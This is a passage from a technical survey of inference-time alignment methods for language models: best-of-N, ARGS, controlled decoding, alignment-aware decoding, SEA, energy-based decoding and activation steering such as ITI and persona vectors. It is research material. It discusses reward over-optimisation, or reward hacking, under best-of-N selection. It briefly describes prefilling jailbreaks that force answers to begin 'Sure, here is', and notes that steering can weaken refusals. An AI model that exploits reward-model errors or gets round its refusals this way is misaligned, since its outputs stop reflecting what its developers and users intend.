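When the model can draw the same answer twice, the divergence is at most the formula's value. For example, with N = 4 and only four possible short answers, the toy model has a win rate of 0.75, counting ties as half a win, and a divergence of 0.50, while the formulas give 0.80 and 0.64. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that such formulas are reasonably tight when each answer is improbable, as in long-form writing.

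Best-of-N can only return an answer the model has sampled. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues point out in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) that if the model gives a good answer with probability σ, the chance of at least one good answer among N is 1 − (1 − σ)^N. With 64 samples, that chance is 47% when σ is 1%, but only 6% when σ is 0.1%.

### A different judge, and over-optimisation

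The N / (N + 1) result holds only when the judge is the same reward model that picked the answer. Balashankar and colleagues observe that in practice the judge is often a different one. If the judge's preferences were unrelated to the reward, the win rate would stay at 0.5 for every N.

Rare errors can do more damage than that. Suppose the judge and the reward model rank 98% of answers identically, but the reward model gives its highest scores to the other 2%, which the judge ranks last. The final column below follows from these assumptions.

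| N | Win rate, same reward | KL, at most | Win rate, judge who rejects the 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.28 |

With 64 draws, there is a 73% chance that at least one is a flawed answer, which best-of-N will then select. The judge's win rate peaks at about 0.76 near N = 7 and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is hard to detect from the KL divergence, which even at N = 64 is far below the limit of 10 that Mudgal and colleagues set for their comparisons. Best-of-N would reach that limit only at about 60,000 draws.

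Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the quality lost relative to an ideal model by

C / N + ε × √N

C measures how much rarer the ideal model's answers are under the original model, and ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. Drawing more answers makes a good one more likely to turn up, which shrinks the first term. It also turns up more of the rare answers on which the reward model is least reliable, which the second term accounts for. The best N depends on C and ε, which a user rarely knows, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Even at the best N, the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the lowest achievable loss is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01.

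They found the same pattern in experiments. On GSM8K, with several language models and the OASST reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose with N and then fell, although the reward of the chosen answers kept rising.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. An answer's weight grows in proportion to its reward above a cut-off, instead of exponentially. Under exponential reweighting with β = 1, an answer that scores 5 points higher gets 148 times the weight, so a single large reward error can dominate. With the new penalty, accuracy hardly fell as N grew, though the user still has to choose β. Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that exponential reweighting can miss the best achievable loss at every β, so a more exact sampler would not remove the part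 of the risk that comes from the target itself.

Over-optimisation also depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran best-of-N on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one reward model and two sets of 200 maths problems. As N increased from 8 to 64, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.5% to 57.0%. On the harder MATH benchmark, it fell from 19.5% to 16.0%, a difference of seven problems, while the average reward rose from 4.84 to 7.41.

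Their ordinary decoding baseline did better on MATH than any of these, with 27.5% accuracy and an average reward of 6.19. The best of eight answers should not have a lower average reward than a single answer drawn the same way, so the baseline probably used different sampling settings. The comparison between values of N is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with the baseline.

### ARGS: scoring unfinished text as if it were finished

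ARGS ("alignment as reward-guided search") brings the reward model into every step. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the k most probable next tokens, append each in turn to the text so far, score the result with the reward model, and compute

score(token) = language model's score + w × reward(text so far + token)

The greedy version picks the token with the highest score and repeats the process.

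The reward model was trained on pairs of complete answers, but ARGS uses it to score fragments. A good answer to the mirror question might begin "Many people believe it brings seven years of bad luck, but". Before the "but", this text looks like the myth itself. The fragment "It" gets the same score whether the model is about to write "It breaks" or "It brings bad luck". In effect, ARGS replaces the average over continuations with the score of an unfinished sentence.

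Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also trained a reward model, which identified the preferred answer in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With w = 1.5 and k = 10, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated ARGS better than or equal to greedy decoding in 64.3% of cases, top-p sampling in 55.3%, and sampling from the 40 most probable tokens in 54.3%. Because these figures include ties, ARGS lost to top-p sampling more often than it won if more than about 11% of those comparisons were ties.

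As w increased, the average reward rose and then fell. Under the exact target, the average reward never decreases as 1/β grows, so this fall could not happen. The same reward model guided and graded the answers, so a disagreement between reward models cannot explain the fall. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer, as one would expect from scoring partial answers.

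The weight also has to suit the reward model's scale and the task. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used a weight of w = 1.0 on HH-RLHF and 0.5 on four other benchmarks for its ARGS baseline, with k = 25.

Estimates of how much ARGS slows decoding differ widely. In the original tests, ARGS took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and k = 10. Yuan and colleagues, using LLaMA-3-8B and a 3-billion-parameter reward model, measured 63 seconds per answer for ARGS and 7 seconds for best-of-64. Best-of-N can generate its candidates in parallel and scores each only once, while ARGS has to wait for reward-model scores at every token.

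### Controlled decoding: predicting the final reward

Controlled decoding trains a separate model, the prefix scorer, to estimate from unfinished text the reward the finished answer will receive. Such an estimator is called a value function. If an opening leads to an answer with reward 1 in 70% of cases and reward 0 in the rest, its value is 0.7.

Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. In the simpler one, CD-FUDGE, the original model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every prefix of each answer. CD-Q adjusts the scorer until its value for a prefix equals the average of its values after each possible next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. At the end of an answer, the value has to equal the reward model's score.

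The decoder can then multiply each token's probability by exp(λ × value), where λ is the intervention strength. This rule exactly solves an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence separately at each token. It still differs from p\*, because it takes the exponential of the average reward instead of the average of the exponentiated reward. In the two-token example, it would multiply both tokens' probabilities by the same factor.

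Alternatively, the decoder draws K short blocks of text, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. The KL bound then applies to each block, and the bounds add up. A 128-token answer has four blocks of 32 tokens, so choosing among four candidates for each block gives a total bound of 4 × 0.64, or about 2.5, compared with 0.64 for choosing once among four whole answers.

How well this works depends on how predictable the reward is. When the researchers rewarded length, blockwise CD-Q with six candidates matched best-of-50. When they rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token control improved little on the baselines and blockwise control did much better, but neither matched best-of-K. On held-out pairs of complete answers, the prefix scorers identified the preferred answer 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Larger blocks, up to the tested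 maximum of 32 tokens, generally gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, perhaps because a longer passage gives the scorer more information.

Some of the gain came with longer answers, and the win rate fell when the team added a penalty to keep the length unchanged. This matters for any claim about helpfulness because LLM judges have biases, including towards length. The scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, but these belong to the same family as the model it was trained for.

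Mudgal and colleagues warn that alignment techniques were inconsistent in improving safety, and that applying them for this purpose "needs to be done with extreme caution". Their main measure, a single win rate that combines helpfulness and harmlessness, could hide such inconsistency. An intervention could raise the win rate by making ordinary answers more helpful without making responses to dangerous requests safer. Methods such as LARA and InferenceGuard add a separate constraint on harm.

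### Alignment-aware decoding: a reward hidden in two models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It solves the reweighting formula for the reward. If the tuned model follows p\* exactly, β × ln(p\* / p) equals the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Comparing the tuned model with its reference, the model DPO started from, therefore gives an implicit reward.

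If the tuned model follows p\*, dividing its probability for the next token by the reference model's gives that token's weight, apart from a factor shared by all tokens. This helps with unfinished text because training has already done the averaging over continuations that a decoder cannot do. The accuracy of that averaging depends on the training, and DPO datasets are often small.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) chooses the token with the highest ratio at each step. To exclude improbable tokens, it applies the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding, again with α = 0.1. The method is a contrast without the starting term, and it is designed to go further than p\*, which retains the reference model's tendencies. In the toy model with β = 4, the ratio is higher for "It", but the reweighted distribution still makes "Seven" 1.65 times as likely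 as "It", so greedy decoding from that distribution gives the false answer.

The researchers tested this on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion, using six preference datasets. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. For two of the datasets, Skywork and Nectar, they also used an external reward model and GPT-4 to evaluate answers to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The table gives the win rate over greedy decoding from the same DPO model.

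| Model | Skywork, reward model | Skywork, GPT-4 | Nectar, reward model | Nectar, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Llama 8B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

On Skywork, the reward model and GPT-4 give roughly the same results. On Nectar, the reward model scored the new method's answers higher in 84% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, while GPT-4 rated them better in only 44%. Reporting only the reward model's results would have made a slight loss look like a large gain.

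Human raters also favored alignment-aware decoding less strongly than GPT-4 did. In 502 comparisons by 40 raters, using the 3B Llama model trained on Skywork, it beat greedy DPO 58.7% of the time and best-of-2 73.5% of the time. If the comparisons were split evenly among the four baselines, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the advantage over greedy DPO is only just distinguishable from chance.

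Best-of-2 takes about as much computation as running the tuned and reference models side by side, so it is a fair but weak baseline. Best-of-4 matched the method on Skywork, but even best-of-50 did not on Nectar or a third dataset, Argilla. The method also beat a variant that keeps the starting term. On the openly released models OLMo-2-7B and 13B, GPT-4 preferred it to that variant in 58% and 56% of cases, and to greedy DPO in 72% and 75%. Most of the benefit on these models seems to come from using the contrast at all, and a smaller part from dropping the starting term.

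When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the 8B model's own reference with a small Llama Instruct model, as in ordinary contrastive decoding, the average reward on Skywork fell from 19.3 to 13.1 or lower. Users therefore need the exact checkpoint from before preference tuning, which many developers do not release. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises an external reward. These evaluations measure overall preference, so they do not show whether the model became more truthful or refused more harmless requests.

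### SEA: adjusting a whole answer with gradients

Yuan and colleagues propose SEA ("simple energy adaptation"), which works on all positions of an answer at once. It starts from the logits of an answer by the original model and calculates a direction of change that increases both the reward and the answer's probability under the original model. It takes a small step in that direction, adds random noise and repeats, typically for up to 50 steps from four starting points. Finally, it converts the logits back to text. The reward model always scores a full-length answer, although before the conversion to text that answer is a blend of possible tokens. The method needs the weights of both models to compute their gradients.

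The tests used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 100 questions from TruthfulQA. The 8B model below is a base model after supervised fine-tuning, and the 1B model is Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 8B harmful | 8B truthful | 8B informative | 1B harmful | 1B truthful | 1B informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.4 | 62 | 100 | 0.8 | 72 | 95 |
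| Best-of-64 | 8.9 | 72 | 98 | 0.8 | 77 | 98 |
| Rejection sampling | 6.0 | 67 | 99 | 1.0 | 86 | 99 |
| ARGS | 8.3 | 73 | 87 | 0.2 | 72 | 99 |
| SEA | 3.9 | 76 | 99 | 0.2 | 89 | 99 |

On the 8B model, ARGS raised the share of truthful answers from 62% to 73% but cut the share of informative ones from 100% to 87%. If the uninformative 13% were all truthful, as refusals are, then 60% of ARGS's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 62% for ordinary decoding. At least 75% of SEA's answers must have been both. On the 1B model, ARGS did not make answers less informative, but it made them far more repetitive and lowered accuracy on MATH from 27.5% to 7.0%, whereas SEA raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.0%.

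The number of harmful answers fell from four to one on the instruction-tuned model. The large gains were on models with little safety training, such as the 1B base model after supervised fine-tuning, where harmful answers fell from 66.0% to 5.6%.

The reward model accounts for only part of that fall. With a single starting point, SEA produced 13.7% harmful answers on this model. When the researchers removed only the reward from the calculation, it produced 31.2%, so about two thirds of the reduction occurred without the reward. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA was no worse without the reward, at 72% compared with 69% with it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the random steps, which explore more answers. Another possibility is that repeated changes to a harmful answer make it less coherent and so less dangerous.

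SEA can also counter prefilling attacks, in which the attacker forces the model's answer to begin with words such as "Sure, here is". With best-of-N, every candidate shares that opening, and the model tends to keep complying. In tests on 50 harmful requests, these attacks never succeeded against the 1B Instruct model with SEA, however long the forced opening was.

This is partly because SEA made words such as "cannot", "illegal" and "unethical" more likely throughout the answer. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether these words also appear in answers to harmless ones.

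### Energy-Based Decoding: rewriting the end of an answer

Energy-Based Decoding scores only complete answers but reuses the good parts of earlier ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, draw four answers and start from the best. They then try to improve it 12 times, each time cutting the current answer at a random point, keeping the text before the cut, letting the original model write a new ending, and scoring the whole result. A better answer always replaces the current one. A worse answer replaces it with probability exp(3.5 × change in reward), where the reward is measured in standard deviations of the first four scores. An answer half a standard deviation worse has a 17% chance of acceptance, which keeps the process from getting stuck.

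In principle, this procedure samples from p\* if it runs long enough. Because the original model writes each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule and only the rewards remain. This cancellation requires that the choice of cut not depend on the answer, which is doubtful if the cuts scale with the answer's length. The procedure also runs for only 12 steps. In practice, the method is a guided search that stays close to the original model.

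The researchers applied it to five base models, which often continue a prompt instead of answering it. The table gives their scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge rates how well a model follows instructions. Power sampling, the comparison method, uses no reward model and favours answers that the base model gives a high probability.

| Base model | Ordinary | Power sampling | Energy-Based Decoding |
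|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 14.6 | 12.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Power sampling without any reward achieved more than half of the largest rise, from 8.8 to 44.5. On the other four models, power sampling did little or made results worse, so the reward model's contribution is clearer, though the gains are smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion on maths problems, and better on programming tasks.

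The main comparison does not include best-of-N. Best-of-10 or best-of-16 would be the natural baseline, because Energy-Based Decoding scores 16 complete answers per question and, if the cuts fall evenly, generates about as much text as ten full answers. On open-ended tasks, it increased the time per question from 21 to 415 seconds with Qwen3-8B-Base and from 15 to 540 seconds with Llama-3-8B. None of the six benchmarks measured truthfulness or refusals.

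The difference between Qwen3 and Llama-3 may come from what the base models write unaided. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* compared examples from both families and found that Qwen3 base models gave organised, informative answers, while Llama-3 base models often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. A reward model can select a good new ending only if the base model generates one, so it helps less when the base model rarely writes a usable answer.

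## Shifting internal activations during generation

Activation steering adds a vector to a language model's activations, which changes the computation that produces its answers. A reward model instead depends on the answers the language model writes. Steering needs no second model and almost no extra computation.

### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual recipe starts with two sets of text that differ in one respect, such as true and false answers to the same questions. The operator runs both sets through the model, records the activations at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

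direction = average activation on true answers − average activation on false answers

At every token, the model then uses

new activation = old activation + α × direction

where α is the intervention strength. A negative α suppresses the behaviour. The recipe assumes that moving further in one direction produces steadily more of the behaviour, which is only roughly true. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector had the reverse effect.

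The toy model shows what happens as α grows. Suppose its final activation consists of two numbers, (1, 2), and each token has two weights. The model multiplies each number by the matching weight and adds the results to get the token's logit. Weights of (0, 1) for "Seven", (1, 0) for "It", (1.5, −0.75) for "I" and (−1, 0) for "Purple" give the same logits as before, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Let the steering direction be (1, 0), so steering adds α to the first number.

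| α | Seven | It | I | Purple | Truthful ("It" or "I") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.231 | 0.007 | 0.612 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.001 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.182 | 0.815 | 0.000 | 0.997 |

Truthfulness keeps rising as α increases, but the probability of the useful answer, "It breaks", peaks near α = 2 and then falls below its starting point. This happens because "I", the start of "I have no comment", has a larger weight on the first number than "It" does. A real steering vector could have the same flaw if many of the true answers used to build it were refusals. Real steering usually acts several layers before the logits, and the later layers transform the shift, so its effects are less regular than in this example.

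### Inference-Time Intervention step by step

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues published in 2023, applies the idea to truthfulness. They paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA with its reference answers, several true and several false, which made 5,918 pairs. They ran every pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of each attention head at the last token.

For each head, they then trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether an answer is true from that head's output alone:

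probability of being true = sigmoid(θ · x)

Here x is the head's output, θ is a list of learned weights, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so this takes 1,024 probes. Many did no better than chance on held-out pairs, but the best, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, was right 83.3% of the time. On TruthfulQA, probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the network holds information about truth that its answers do not reflect.

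ITI ranks the heads by probe accuracy and changes only the top K. The researchers tried various values and chose K = 48, about 5% of the heads.

Each chosen head needs a direction in which to shift its activations. The probe's weights separate true from false answers best, but the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better for preventing falsehoods. With each direction at its best strength, the difference in averages raised the model's score (the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate) from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%. A random direction gave 31.2%.

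The shift added to each chosen head is

α × σ × θ

where θ is now the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it. If σ is 0.2 and α is 15, the head's output moves by 3. Multiplying by σ means that every head moves by the same number of its own standard deviations. Fifteen is a lot of standard deviations, but a single head contributes little to the model's output, and even a shift of 20 in random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's behaviour.

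ITI applies the same shift for every token the model generates, so an operator can instead add the shift permanently to the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its result. ITI then adds no computation at run time, but it becomes an edit to the weights rather than a decoding-time intervention.

Limiting the shift to a few heads helped to keep answers informative. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads, their best score was 35.4%. Picking individual numbers from across all the heads instead of whole heads raised truthful answers from 45.1% to 55.3%, but lowered informative answers from 94% to about 71%.

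### ITI's results in 2023

The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA with light instruction tuning, whose score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, although the paper's summary calls it truthfulness. The truthful rate alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The informative rate in the table is the score divided by the truthful rate.

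| Model | Score (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Cross-entropy | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 2.16 | 0 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-7B with worked examples | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | – | – |
| LLaMA-7B with both | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | – | – |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 99 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 98 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
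| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 93 | 2.63 | 0 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 84 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

With ITI, Alpaca became much more truthful and hardly less informative. Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA, gained 33 percentage points in truthfulness but lost about 9 in informativeness. Together, these two rates imply that at least 72% of Vicuna's answers were both truthful and informative with ITI, compared with at most 56% without it.

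The methods in the LLaMA rows used the same 5% of the questions. Putting those questions and their answers into the prompt as worked examples made LLaMA about as truthful as ITI did, without making it less informative. Adding ITI to the worked examples raised truthfulness by 4 points and lowered informativeness by about as much.

In the paper's examples, ITI replaced some falsehoods with useful answers and others with refusals. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the unsteered model said you would have seven years of bad luck, but with ITI it said that "the pieces will break". When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, the unsteered model answered chocolate, and with ITI it answered "I have no comment".

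### How the results change with strength

As Li and colleagues raised the strength α on LLaMA-7B, the model gave more truthful answers but also replied "I have no comment" more often. The combined score rose and then fell, as in the toy model, because beyond a certain strength the loss of informativeness outweighed the gain in truthfulness. They chose α = 15, near the peak.

The prompt in the ITI experiments instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Part of ITI's effect could therefore come from the model following that instruction more closely, and a prompt without it might give a different curve.

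Two measurements on ordinary web text show how much ITI disturbed the models in general. The first is the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities with and without ITI. The second is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. ITI raised Alpaca's cross-entropy by 0.36, so the typical probability Alpaca gave to the correct token fell by about 30%. It raised Vicuna's by 0.73, which roughly halved the typical probability. If Vicuna's KL divergence per token were as large in its answers as on web text, the total would pass Mudgal and colleagues' limit of 10 per answer after eight tokens.

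### Probes and test questions from one benchmark

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA both to find ITI's directions and to test the method. To avoid testing on the same questions they had used to find the directions, they split the questions in half. They trained the probes, ranked the heads and computed the directions on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. They had earlier chosen K and α using 81 of the questions, which were also in the later tests, but this leak is small because they set only two numbers this way.

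A larger problem remains despite the split, because both halves have the same style, categories of misconception and convention that "I have no comment" counts as true. A direction that captures what TruthfulQA rewards would score well on the second half even if it had little to do with truth elsewhere.

The researchers therefore tried the same directions and settings on three other datasets. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. These gains suggest that the directions carry over to some extent. But in all three tests the model had to choose among given answers (for the first two, between the right one and a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4). It could not refuse or hedge, so the tests don't measure ITI's main drawback.

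Shifting activations seems to help newer models less. In Sun's test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 questions, ITI scored 56% at its best setting, while greedy decoding scored 58%. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) found only modest gains on LLaMA2-7B-Chat.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also change behaviours it was not aimed at. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested five steering methods on three instruction-tuned models and measured the effects on 18 datasets, covering areas such as hallucination, bias, reasoning, morality and flattery. They scored each method on effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement in the target behaviour that it achieved, and on what they call entanglement, the typical size of the changes in all the other areas.

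The table divides effectiveness by entanglement for steering against hallucination. A negative number means that steering made the model hallucinate more.

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Removes the part of the activation along the difference in averages | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ACE | Resets that part to a typical value instead of zero | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
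| CAA | Adds the difference in averages after the user's instruction | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| PCA | Adds the main direction of variation at one layer | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |
| LAT | Adds a similar direction at several layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |

PCA had the best ratio on Llama and the second worst on Gemma, where four of the five methods backfired. Ratios were higher for steering against bias, but steering achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement.

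Side effects were largest on social behaviours, such as uncritical agreement with the user, and on moral and political judgement. They exceeded 10 points there on Llama and reached about 5 on the other two models, while reasoning changed by less than 2. Some of the effects had no obvious connection to the target. Steering against hallucinations that contradict a supplied text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Two methods with the same target could also have different side effects. On Llama, both PCA and CAA reduced unsupported factual claims, but PCA also reduced contradictions of supplied text while CAA increased them.

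Siu and colleagues limited side effects in two ways. Their standard procedure discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. (ITI's divergences of 0.4 to 1.4 would have failed such a filter, although they were measured on different text.) They also tried conditional steering, which acts only when the activations on a prompt resemble a stored pattern. It usually worked at least as well as unfiltered steering, with fewer side effects. It did poorly against bias because the bias questions too closely resembled ordinary instructions, so the steering switched on when it should have stayed off.

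In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied many more behaviours, 67 in all, from concision and thoroughness to refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they computed a difference in averages and checked that adding it changed the behaviour as intended. This left 52 usable directions for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They then steered with each direction at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and an LLM judge scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

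Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse. That could distort measurements of helpfulness, since LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, though length explained at most 19% of the side effects.

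Both studies point to the same danger for safety: steering a model towards a harmless aim can weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

### Forecasting side effects

Comparing the directions of vectors is a poor way to predict their side effects. The common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict its effect on refusals, so low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe.

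Similarity cannot predict side effects in every case because it is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Steering a model to be more honest about its doubts may therefore make its answers less complete.

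Ong and colleagues' own forecast needs only ordinary, unsteered text, about 1,300 to 2,000 answers per model. They train a probe for each behaviour at a layer somewhat after the one where steering would act. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one. If v is the steering direction and r is the probe for some other behaviour, the forecast is

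predicted side effect = (W v) · r

W v estimates the shift when it reaches the later layer, and its dot product with r measures how much of that behaviour the shift contains. A positive result means more of the behaviour and a negative one less.

In the tenth of cases where the method predicted the largest effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The method was less good at finding the largest effects. A list of the behaviours that tend to react most to any steering did better, but compiling one requires steering the model many times. The method's predicted ranking of side effects for a new vector correlated at 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, while two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.83 to 0.91 with each other. The predictions are accurate enough to help an operator decide what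 to test first, but not to replace the tests.

### The cost in capability, compared with a prompt

Estimates of how much steering harms general ability vary widely. Siu and colleagues found reasoning almost unchanged. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports large losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny" and adjusts features, which are directions that a separate network has learned to associate with particular concepts. The researchers applied 14 such requests while Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on the 8B model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on the 70B model. Coherence, which an LLM judge rated out of 5, fell from 4.57 to 2.24 on the 8B model and from 4.95 to 3.89 on the 70B model.

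When the researchers put the same requests in the prompt, accuracy and coherence did not fall, although the requested style was somewhat weaker. The kind of request therefore cannot explain the losses. Siu and colleagues' KL filter probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The tests also differed. Sprejer and colleagues made the model write out its reasoning, so steering could disturb many tokens, and they counted answers without the required format as wrong.

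Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects overall.

On the 2B model, raising the concept score also made answers less helpful. All scores run from 0 to 2. The prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of answers to the user's instruction by 0.11. Adding a plain difference in averages raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. The strongest activation method, A-PSR, learns its direction by training and adjusts its strength at each token. It raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered fluency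 by only 0.07, but it lowered relevance by 0.48. In general, learned methods had better trade-offs than directions computed from averages, and stronger steering had larger side effects.

Steering might still beat prompting on truthfulness, because these results are for expressing arbitrary concepts, which is a different task from avoiding falsehoods. But ITI also did worse than worked examples in the prompt in 2023, so a good prompt is a sensible baseline to test before steering a model.

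### Persona vectors and activation caps

Two lines of work associated with Anthropic have tried to keep the benefits of steering while losing less capability. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on alignment training, explains that the method can find a trait's vector from only a written description of the trait. It takes the difference between the model's average activations on answers with and without the trait, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

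An operator can subtract a persona vector while the model generates text. Alternatively, in preventative steering, a developer adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should not need to build the trait into the weights. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU. However, it works by changing the weights during fine-tuning instead of intervening at decoding time.

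In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. With preventative steering, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across all strengths and answers stayed coherent, but much of the trait often remained. Subtracting the vector during generation brought the trait below 6% and kept coherence above 89% in most cases, except for hallucination on Llama, where coherence fell to 40% at the highest strength. The two versions are hard to compare because subtraction started from the original models, which showed little of either trait, and the team did not measure subtraction's effect on MMLU.

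Other behavior also changed while MMLU scores stayed stable. Preventative steering against hallucination made all three models refuse many more harmful requests, perhaps partly by undoing damage from the fine-tuning data. Tang and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so the models may have become less helpful in a way that would not show up in MMLU or coherence scores.

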